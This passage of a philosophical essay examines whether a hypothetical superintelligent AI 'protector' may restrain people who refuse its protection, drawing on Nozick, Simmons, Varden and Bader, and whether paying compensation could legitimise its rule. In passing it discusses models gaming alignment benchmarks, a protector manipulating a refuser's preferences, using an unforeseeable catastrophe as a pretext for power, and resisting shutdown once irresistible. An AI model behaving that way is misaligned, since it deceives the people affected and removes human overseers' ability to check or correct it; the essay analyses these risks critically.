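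Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report for their review and described their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing.

Even strong evidence might not reach Greta. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had much better access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. A protector might have an even better reason for secrecy, since details of how it worked could help someone attack it, but Greta would still not have seen the evidence.

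She could rely on an expert who had seen everything. Nozick does not say whether that would satisfy her right, and experts may read the evidence differently from the company that produced it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. She notes that models may do well on alignment benchmarks simply because training has taught them to game the benchmarks.

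The protector would also have to give Greta evidence that she, or people she trusts, could check without its help. Convincing her would not be enough, because a superintelligence could probably persuade her that it was reliable whether or not it was. Anthropic's report includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. The company may find that useful, but a similar review by the protector would give Greta no independent reason to trust it.

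These documents are about catastrophic harm from existing models rather than fair trials, and better methods may appear before anyone builds a protector. On present evidence, however, Greta would be entitled to resist punishment by the protector, and it could not rightly punish her for resisting. It could still stop her from acting on tea leaves, since people can tell without a superintelligence that tea leaves do not identify thieves. It would have much weaker grounds for stopping a careful panel if it had only its own unproven verdict to rely on.

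### Shielding clients instead

A human agency forbids risky punishment in advance because an innocent client might be dead before the agency could finish checking. A superintelligent protector might be able to wait until the last moment to intervene. It could stop Greta's stick an inch from a client's back and leave her free to investigate, make accusations and demand compensation.

Let *r* be the chance that Greta's target is innocent and *f* the chance that the shield fails. An innocent client then gets a beating in

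*r* × *f*

of her attempts. If *r* is 4.1 per cent and the shield fails once in a thousand times, this happens about 41 times in a million. The epileptic driver's neighbours would have little reason to ban him if a device stopped his car safely at the first sign of a seizure, and the protector would have little reason to ban Greta's panel.

One objection is that people should not have to live behind shields so that others can take risks with them. If a stranger fires a gun at me, I may have him stopped even if I am standing behind bulletproof glass. This seems right, so the protector may forbid Greta to act on tea leaves even if it could block every blow. The shield matters more for procedures that honest people could reasonably use. Nozick allows people to forbid risky acts only when the risk is serious enough, and a panel that is usually right poses very little risk to people this well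 protected.

Shielding can also damage Greta's rights as much as a ban would. If the protector shielded every client permanently, she could never punish any of them, even the man who stole her cow. The protector would therefore have to lower the shield once it found him guilty. Many people would be uncomfortable watching it stand aside while she beat him, but that discomfort comes from Locke's idea, which Nozick shares, that private people may punish, and the protector's technology does not remove it.

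A shield that lasted only while the protector checked the facts would be the smallest restriction that still protected innocent clients. Only a protector fast and capable enough to intervene at the last moment could provide one. A slower agency has a better case for a ban, so in this respect a more powerful protector has less permission to restrain people.

### When one refuser could endanger everyone

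Side constraints forbid the protector to wrong one refuser in order to save several other people. Nozick does not settle whether they would still forbid it if the refuser might kill everyone. In a note, he asks whether people may violate rights to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and says he hopes "largely to avoid" the question.

The protector may often restrain a refuser on grounds open to anyone. If Owen is about to start a machine with a 5 per cent chance of killing everybody, the protector may stop him for the same reason that anyone may stop a man who plays Russian roulette on strangers. Owen's honesty and his belief that the machine is safe make little difference. Nozick imagines that you are at the bottom of a well and someone throws an innocent man down it. He asks whether you may kill the man with a ray gun before he crushes you. Nozick leaves the question open, but he thinks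 that innocent people who are themselves a threat fall under different principles from innocent bystanders. Switching off Owen's machine is much easier to justify than killing the falling man.

An exception for catastrophe would matter when the danger still depended on somebody's future decision, or when the protector could avert it only by wronging people who posed no danger. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), for example, Bostrom imagines that physicists had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never do it, but among billions a few would. He argues that a civilisation in this position might survive only with extremely effective preventive policing, which could require watching nearly everyone.

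In that world, the protector could not ignore even Ida. She has threatened nobody, and any harm would depend on a wrong decision she has not made, so Nozick's ordinary principles forbid the protector from searching her kitchen. But if it respects every refuser's rights this strictly, somebody will sooner or later destroy a city. People who think rights can never be overridden must accept that loss, but anyone else should probably think they can be overridden here.

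If there is an exception, it cannot cover every small chance of disaster. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. A protector that acted on such figures could stop almost any new technology, and Rothbard's warning that "the sky is the limit" would be fair. Nozick writes of avoiding a horror, which suggests that the horror must be likely unless somebody acts. He gives no threshold, and any exact one would be somewhat arbitrary.

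The protector might also be the only party able to estimate the danger, and the lack of proof that it is reliable matters most in that case. People can test its judgement about thefts against thousands of cases with known answers, but they have no record of past human extinctions against which to test its forecasts of extinction. A catastrophe that nobody else could foresee would also give a protector that wanted more power a very good excuse. The people it overrides should therefore at least be able to have others examine the evidence, before the override if there is time and afterwards if not.

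Even a justified search would give the protector no authority over the rest of Ida's life. She would still have her right, and the exception would permit the protector to violate it because the alternative was so terrible. The exception would cover only what was needed to avert the catastrophe, so if the protector could detect the bomb from outside her house, it would not be justified in going in.

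## Whether compensation could make the override legitimate

A protector might want to govern refusers permanently and pay them for it. Suppose Greta takes her complaints against the protector's clients to a careful panel of neighbours, which the protector has no right to close. The protector closes the panel anyway, decides all her disputes itself and sends her a large cheque every year. Whether the money could make its rule over her legitimate depends partly on what legitimacy is. The philosophers below write about human states, so applying their arguments to a superintelligence extends them beyond what they propose.

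### Doing good and having a right to rule

The political philosopher A. John Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, separates two ways of judging a state. To *justify* the state is to show, against people who think there should be none, that some realistic kind of state is morally acceptable and better than living without one. *Legitimacy* concerns a particular state and a particular person. A state is legitimate over you if it alone has the right to impose new duties on you, to have you obey them and to force you if you don't. The same state can therefore be legitimate over your neighbour, who agreed to join it, but not over you, if you never agreed.

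Simmons compares the state to a business. An insurance company may be efficient and charitable, and its customers may be delighted with it, but it can't enrol you without asking and send you a bill, even if doing so benefits you. Similarly, a stranger who mows your lawn every week without being asked doesn't become entitled to give you orders. On this view, which Simmons takes from Locke, a state's virtues don't give it rights over you. Those rights have to come from your own dealings with it, above all from your free and informed consent.

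States do things that no insurance company does, such as suppressing violence, and a state might collapse if too many people stayed out. Simmons replies that a state may defend itself against people who attack it, but that staying out is not an attack. He thinks a state that could survive only by forcing unwilling people to take part would have no right to survive that way. This is hard to accept if its collapse would be a disaster. But a protector with nearly everyone as a client would not collapse because Ida stayed on her farm. Simmons says that people in isolated regions who have no real dealings with a state owe it no more than foreigners do, and Ida is such a person.

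Other philosophers use "legitimate" in a weaker sense, to mean only that a state does no wrong when it uses force, even if nobody has a duty to obey it. A protector that stops Greta from acting on tea leaves could be legitimate in this sense without having any authority over her.

### What Nozick claims for the agency

Nozick is cautious about the legitimacy of his own dominant agency. He compares it to a restaurant, which may serve and bill you if you choose to eat there but was never entitled to be chosen. Likewise, the agency is entitled to act for its clients but not to be dominant.

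Nozick offers one further argument for the dominant agency, based on a puzzle about punishment. Locke let anyone punish a wrongdoer, and Nozick can't see how that would work. Sadists might race to be first, or an offender might arrange for a friend to punish him lightly. Perhaps, then, the right to punish belongs to everyone jointly, and they must act together or appoint someone. The dominant agency would have the best claim to act because nearly everyone has appointed it. As Nozick puts it, "Having more entitlements to act, it is more entitled to act." If 980 people out of 1,000 are clients, the agency acts without the authority of only 20, whereas an independent who punishes alone acts without the authority of 999.

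Varden objects in a footnote that this doesn't follow, because only the whole group can exercise a right that belongs to everybody jointly. She seems right, since nine of a house's ten joint owners can't sell it if the tenth objects. Nozick's comparison may explain why people *think* a dominant agency has special standing, which is partly why he uses it, but it gives the agency no authority over the other 20.

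Nozick's view also gives refusers some protection. He says clients and independents remain in a state of nature towards each other, with the same rights as any two people there. The protector's rules would therefore not be law for Greta, though she would still have to respect other people's rights. People who act for a state have no special immunity if they violate someone's rights, and a protective agency can't limit its liability towards people who never agreed to deal with it. A company that ran a protector could not use its terms of service to cap Greta's damages.

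### A public authority

Because honest people favour different procedures, Varden would move enforcement from private parties to a public authority that represents everyone. If only such an authority can enforce rights without wronging anyone, she argues, nobody in its territory may stay independent or refuse to help pay for courts that protect everyone. A right to refuse would be a right to deny other people any rightful way of dealing with you. She replies to Simmons on the same grounds, arguing that whatever justifies the state also makes it legitimate, even if people don't consent, because they need it to enforce their rights at all.

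Varden's argument comes from Immanuel Kant, to whom Nozick also appeals. *Nozick's Kantian Roots* (Varden 2026) counts Nozick, Rawls and Onora O'Neill among the leading figures in the Kantian debates of the 1970s. But Nozick takes from Kant the idea that nobody may use another person without consent, while Varden objects to anyone living under another person's private will.

A superintelligence would not remove Varden's problem. Nozick says that his case for banning risky private punishment rests on people's ignorance, and he asks whether anyone could forbid the punishment of a guilty person if everybody knew all the facts. He notes that even then, people might disagree about how much punishment an act deserves. Libertarians also disagree about copyright, so two libertarian agencies might fight over whether someone may print a book. A protector that knew every fact about a burglary would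 still have to choose between, say, a two-year and a three-year sentence, and there might be no correct answer.

Impartiality alone would not give an AI protector the authority Varden wants. An arbitrator from abroad can be perfectly impartial between Greta and a client without representing either of them, and a protector that works for its clients is still a private enforcer, however fair its judgements are. It could perhaps serve a public authority. If Greta had the same vote as everyone else for the legislature that set the sentence, and the protector only applied that sentence, she would no longer be living under the clients' private choice. The authority would then come from the legislature, and the protector's intelligence and compensation payments would add nothing to it.

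Simmons raises two doubts about Kant's version of the argument. First, if the members of a society are already secure, one person's refusal to join hardly injures them, and she may threaten them less than the criminals among them do. Second, even if everybody must join *some* state, Kant doesn't explain why it has to be the one that happens to surround them. The first doubt seems decisive in Ida's case, because she has no disputes for anyone to settle. It is weaker in Greta's, because she and the client she accuses need some way to settle their quarrel that isn't simply his or hers. Varden's argument supports a common court for such quarrels much better than it supports rule over someone who keeps to herself.

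### Whether origins matter

Rothbard objects in his Mises Daily chapter that no actual state arose in the way Nozick describes. The objection is awkward for Nozick because he insists on real history when he discusses property. On his view, a thief isn't entitled to his loot merely because his victims could have given it to him.

Bader, in *Counterfactual justifications of the state*, explains how an imaginary history could matter to whether an actual state is justified. While everyone respects everyone else's rights, actual history determines who is entitled to what. Once somebody has violated rights, putting the wrong right requires asking what would have happened without it. A state with an unjust past can therefore be justified if similar institutions would have arisen had no state violated anyone's rights. Nozick's story is an attempt to work out what those institutions would have been.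 Bader uses "justification" and "legitimacy" interchangeably to mean a liberty to enforce rights and prevent risky private justice, which is close to the weaker sense of "legitimacy".

Suppose a company switches on a protector that behaves like a perfect minimal state, without asking anyone. Simmons holds that a minimal state imposed by force on people who never became clients would have no more right to enforce justice than any group of its subjects. Bader's approach gives the company a possible defence, because most people might have signed up if asked. But they might have preferred several weaker systems that could check one another. Bader acknowledges that the answer depends on an empirical claim about protection markets, and that the same principles lead to anarchism if no single agency would have become dominant. Nobody has good evidence for such a claim about a technology that doesn't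 exist yet.

Even a favourable answer would do little to justify ruling Greta. It would show that people would have accepted a certain kind of institution, not that they would have chosen this particular company. Greta might well have refused to join in the imaginary history too. Nozick's story always includes independents, and by the end the agency may stop them only from using bad procedures.

A vote would be a better start than a company's decision. If 980 of 1,000 people vote for the protector and mean to become its clients, it has 980 willing clients, but the other 20 have put their refusal on record. On Nozick's view, the majority can't authorise the protector to do anything to those 20 that a single voter could not have done. On Varden's view, a vote might bind them, but only as part of a public system in which they had equal standing.

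Even unanimous agreement may not justify an arrangement if the party offering it created the danger people are trying to escape. Bader imagines a dictator who lets the people write a new constitution but stays in power if they fail to agree. They might all accept a poor constitution to avoid something worse, and he doubts that their consent would fully justify the result. A company that had already switched on its protector would be in the dictator's position if it offered people a choice between a charter and continued rule on its own terms. If the threat came from somebody else's dangerous AI, their agreement would be more like a patient's consent to surgery, which is reluctant but can still be valid.

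### The case for paying

Neither a company's decision nor a vote gives the protector authority over Greta, so a defender of the override has to rely on compensation, which has a good deal in its favor. Full compensation is a demanding standard because it must leave Greta no worse off in her own judgment, so the protector can't meet it by giving her what the protector thinks is good for her. Payment also moves the burden of the override from her to the clients who wanted it. And if the override is going to happen anyway, compensating her is plainly better than not doing so.

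Suppose the protector has to break down Ida's door to search for a bomb that could destroy a city, and finds nothing. Without compensation, she alone would pay for the door and lose a day's work so that millions of other people could be safe.

Governments also take houses for public use and pay the owners, and most people don't think this makes them tyrannies. If it is acceptable for a government to take Taney's house, it may seem acceptable for a protector to take over Greta's disputes.

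But if the government may take Taney's house in that example, it is because it already had authority over him. The duty to pay limits how it may use that authority. Payment doesn't create the authority, since a rich neighbour who offered Taney the same sum would not gain a right to evict him. The protector has no such authority over Greta.

### Full payment and a remaining complaint

Suppose 1,000 clients would each pay up to $200 a year, or $200,000 in total, to have the protector decide Greta's disputes instead of her panel. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that Greta doesn't care whether anybody asks her. She would need at least $30,000 to be no worse off. If she and the clients had bargained and split the gains equally, she would have received $115,000.

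| Arrangement | Greta receives | Greta's net gain | Clients' net gain | Who decides whether it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greta keeps her panel | $0 | $0 | $0 | Greta |
| Override without payment | $0 | −$30,000 | $200,000 | The protector |
| Override with full compensation | $30,000 | $0 | $170,000 | The protector |
| Override with market compensation | $115,000 | $85,000 | $85,000 | The protector |
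| Agreement | $115,000 | $85,000 | $85,000 | Greta and the clients |

Full compensation leaves Greta as well off as she was. She can still complain that the clients have kept all $170,000 of the gains, just as the film company kept all the gains from using the orchard without asking. The protector can answer that complaint by paying her $115,000.

The last two rows of the table then show the same amounts of money. But if the clients had needed her agreement, Greta could have insisted that the arrangement end after two years, or that the protector stay out of a quarrel with her sister. She could have held out for $150,000, or refused out of stubbornness. Under the override, she receives what she would probably have got by bargaining, but she can no longer set terms or refuse.

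Greta may still have a complaint even though she is $85,000 better off, unless rights protect only people's welfare. Suppose that next year the protector chooses her doctor, and the year after that her job, and pays her generously each time. If payment made its rule legitimate, she could never object to any order as long as the cheque was large enough. Few people would call someone in that position free, however rich she became.

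A superintelligence makes this problem harder. One of Nozick's reasons for requiring consent is that bargaining is usually the only good way to find the right price. That reason would not apply to a protector that could predict the result of any negotiation. Nozick would then have to rely on his brief remark about using people as means, and on his rule that a refusal doesn't count as an obstacle to consent.

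### Who sets the sum?

These figures assume that somebody knows what Greta has lost. Nozick says that, for ordinary wrongs, only the victim or someone she appoints may collect compensation. If the first person to start proceedings could exclude everyone else, the wrongdoer might have a friend start first and drag out the case. An arbitrary rule might choose whoever follows the victim in the alphabet, but Nozick wonders whether people would then prey on their alphabetical neighbours. His main reason is that the wrongdoer owes the debt to the victim, so she seems the right person to decide how to enforce it.

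A protector that decided how much it owed Greta would be an even less suitable judge than the wrongdoer's friend. But Greta can't set the amount herself either. If she decided guilt by reading tea leaves, she could demand a trillion dollars to prevent a ban that the protector was entitled to impose. An assessor whom both sides accepted would be fairer, as long as the protector didn't control the assessor's job or information. Such a person might be hard to find in a world that depended on the protector for nearly everything.

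Greta's loss of control may also be impossible to price. A sailor who signs on for two years sells some control over his life by agreeing to obey the captain, but he knows the wages, the length of the voyage and roughly what the captain may order. Greta would have no such terms, and nobody can say what would compensate her for an open-ended power to command her until they know what the commands will be. The protector could price each order as it came, but it would still decide which orders to give.

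Some refusers, like Rothbard's committed anarchist, may not be satisfied by any amount of compensation. Bader thinks this limits the cases in which Nozick's account can justify a state but doesn't refute the account. That is reasonable if such people are rare. But those who turn down an excellent protector are likely to include the people who care most about governing themselves, so Bader's exception could cover many of the refusers compensation is meant to satisfy.

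### When the payer is extremely rich

Nozick expects the duty to compensate to prevent bans that cost more than they are worth. Great wealth would weaken this check. Suppose that before the protector made them rich, the 1,000 clients would each have paid only $2 a year to have Greta's panel closed. They could have raised $2,000, far less than the $30,000 she would need in compensation, so they would have left her alone. The protector then makes them a hundred times richer, and they are willing to pay $200 each, or $200,000 in total. Greta has stayed out of the new economy and would still need $30,000. The clients can now afford to close her panel, although it is no more dangerous than before and she minds losing it just as much.

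Wealth doesn't make people pay more for something than it is worth to them, but a dollar means much less to a rich client than to Greta, so comparing amounts of money no longer shows whose loss matters more. If the protector could produce whatever Greta wanted at almost no cost, the clients would give up almost nothing to compensate her. Compensation might still leave her no worse off, but it would no longer discourage bans. A protector this rich would need a limit on bans that didn't depend on cost, such as a level of danger that a procedure must reach before anyone may forbid it.

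### If she sends the cheque back

Greta might return the money. If the protector had stopped her only from using tea leaves, returning it would not lift the ban, since otherwise anyone could escape a justified restriction by refusing payment. The protector would have to keep the money available in case she changed her mind. If it had closed her careful panel, returning the money would make it clearer that she had not agreed to the closure. Keeping the money would not show that she had agreed, just as a robbery victim who accepts damages doesn't approve of the robbery.

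The protector might instead try to persuade her to care less about her panel, so that it would owe her less compensation. Reducing the amount from $30,000 to $3,000 a year would save it $27,000 a year. It might even persuade her to become a client and then point to her consent.

Many social scientists, following Weber, call a government legitimate if its subjects believe that it is. Simmons raises a similar objection here, that a state could then create its own legitimacy by "indoctrination or mind control". He adds that oppressed people have often come to believe that rulers who had only power over them also had a right to rule. He thinks consent gives authority only if it is free and informed.

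If Greta gives up her panel because the protector shows her good evidence that it convicts innocent people, the protector has treated her as a reasonable person should be treated. But this is hard to tell apart from skilful manipulation, which might feel the same to her. Measuring her loss by what she wanted before the protector approached her would help, unless the protector had already been influencing her for years. People she trusted could also check the evidence that changed her mind, though the protector might have influenced them too.

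### What would make it pay?

Nozick concedes that an ultraminimal state "actually might fail to provide this compensation". Its operators would have a duty to compensate, and he assumes that people generally do their duty. He admits that one would feel more confident if the operators also had another incentive.

A human agency may have a reason to pay compensation. Clients who are ashamed of its conduct can move to a rival, and the independents it cheats may be able to make trouble. A protector that nobody could resist would have little to fear from either. Bader is not troubled by the assumption that the agency pays, because he is asking what would have happened if no state had violated anyone's rights, and an agency that failed to pay would have violated them. That is a fair way to work out an imaginary history, but it gives Greta no reason to expect that she will be paid.

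The builders could require the protector to deposit the compensation with independent trustees before it restrained anyone. This would guard against delay and honest disputes, but an irresistible protector could take the money back. If people kept the power to shut it down when it failed to pay, Greta would be much safer, but the protector would no longer be irresistible. Without that power, her compensation depends entirely on the protector's good character, which nobody yet knows how to demonstrate.

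### What payment can and cannot do

Bader distinguishes compensation that helps to make an act permissible from payment that remedies a wrong. If Greta relies on tea leaves and can't afford a better method, the protector may stop her only if it compensates her for the disadvantage, so the compensation is part of what permits it to use force. That makes the restraint legitimate in the weaker sense. In Ida's case, any permission to search comes from the danger to the city, and payment keeps her from bearing the burden alone.

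When the protector closes Greta's careful panel, paying her can only repair the wrong. Bader says that such repair does not justify the original act. If the protector pays her every December and keeps the panel closed every January, it repairs the past year's wrong and then commits a new one.

The money does not give Greta a duty to obey in any of these cases. On Simmons's account, she would have to agree freely to the protector's rule. On Varden's, the protector would have to answer to an authority that represented Greta and the protector's clients equally.
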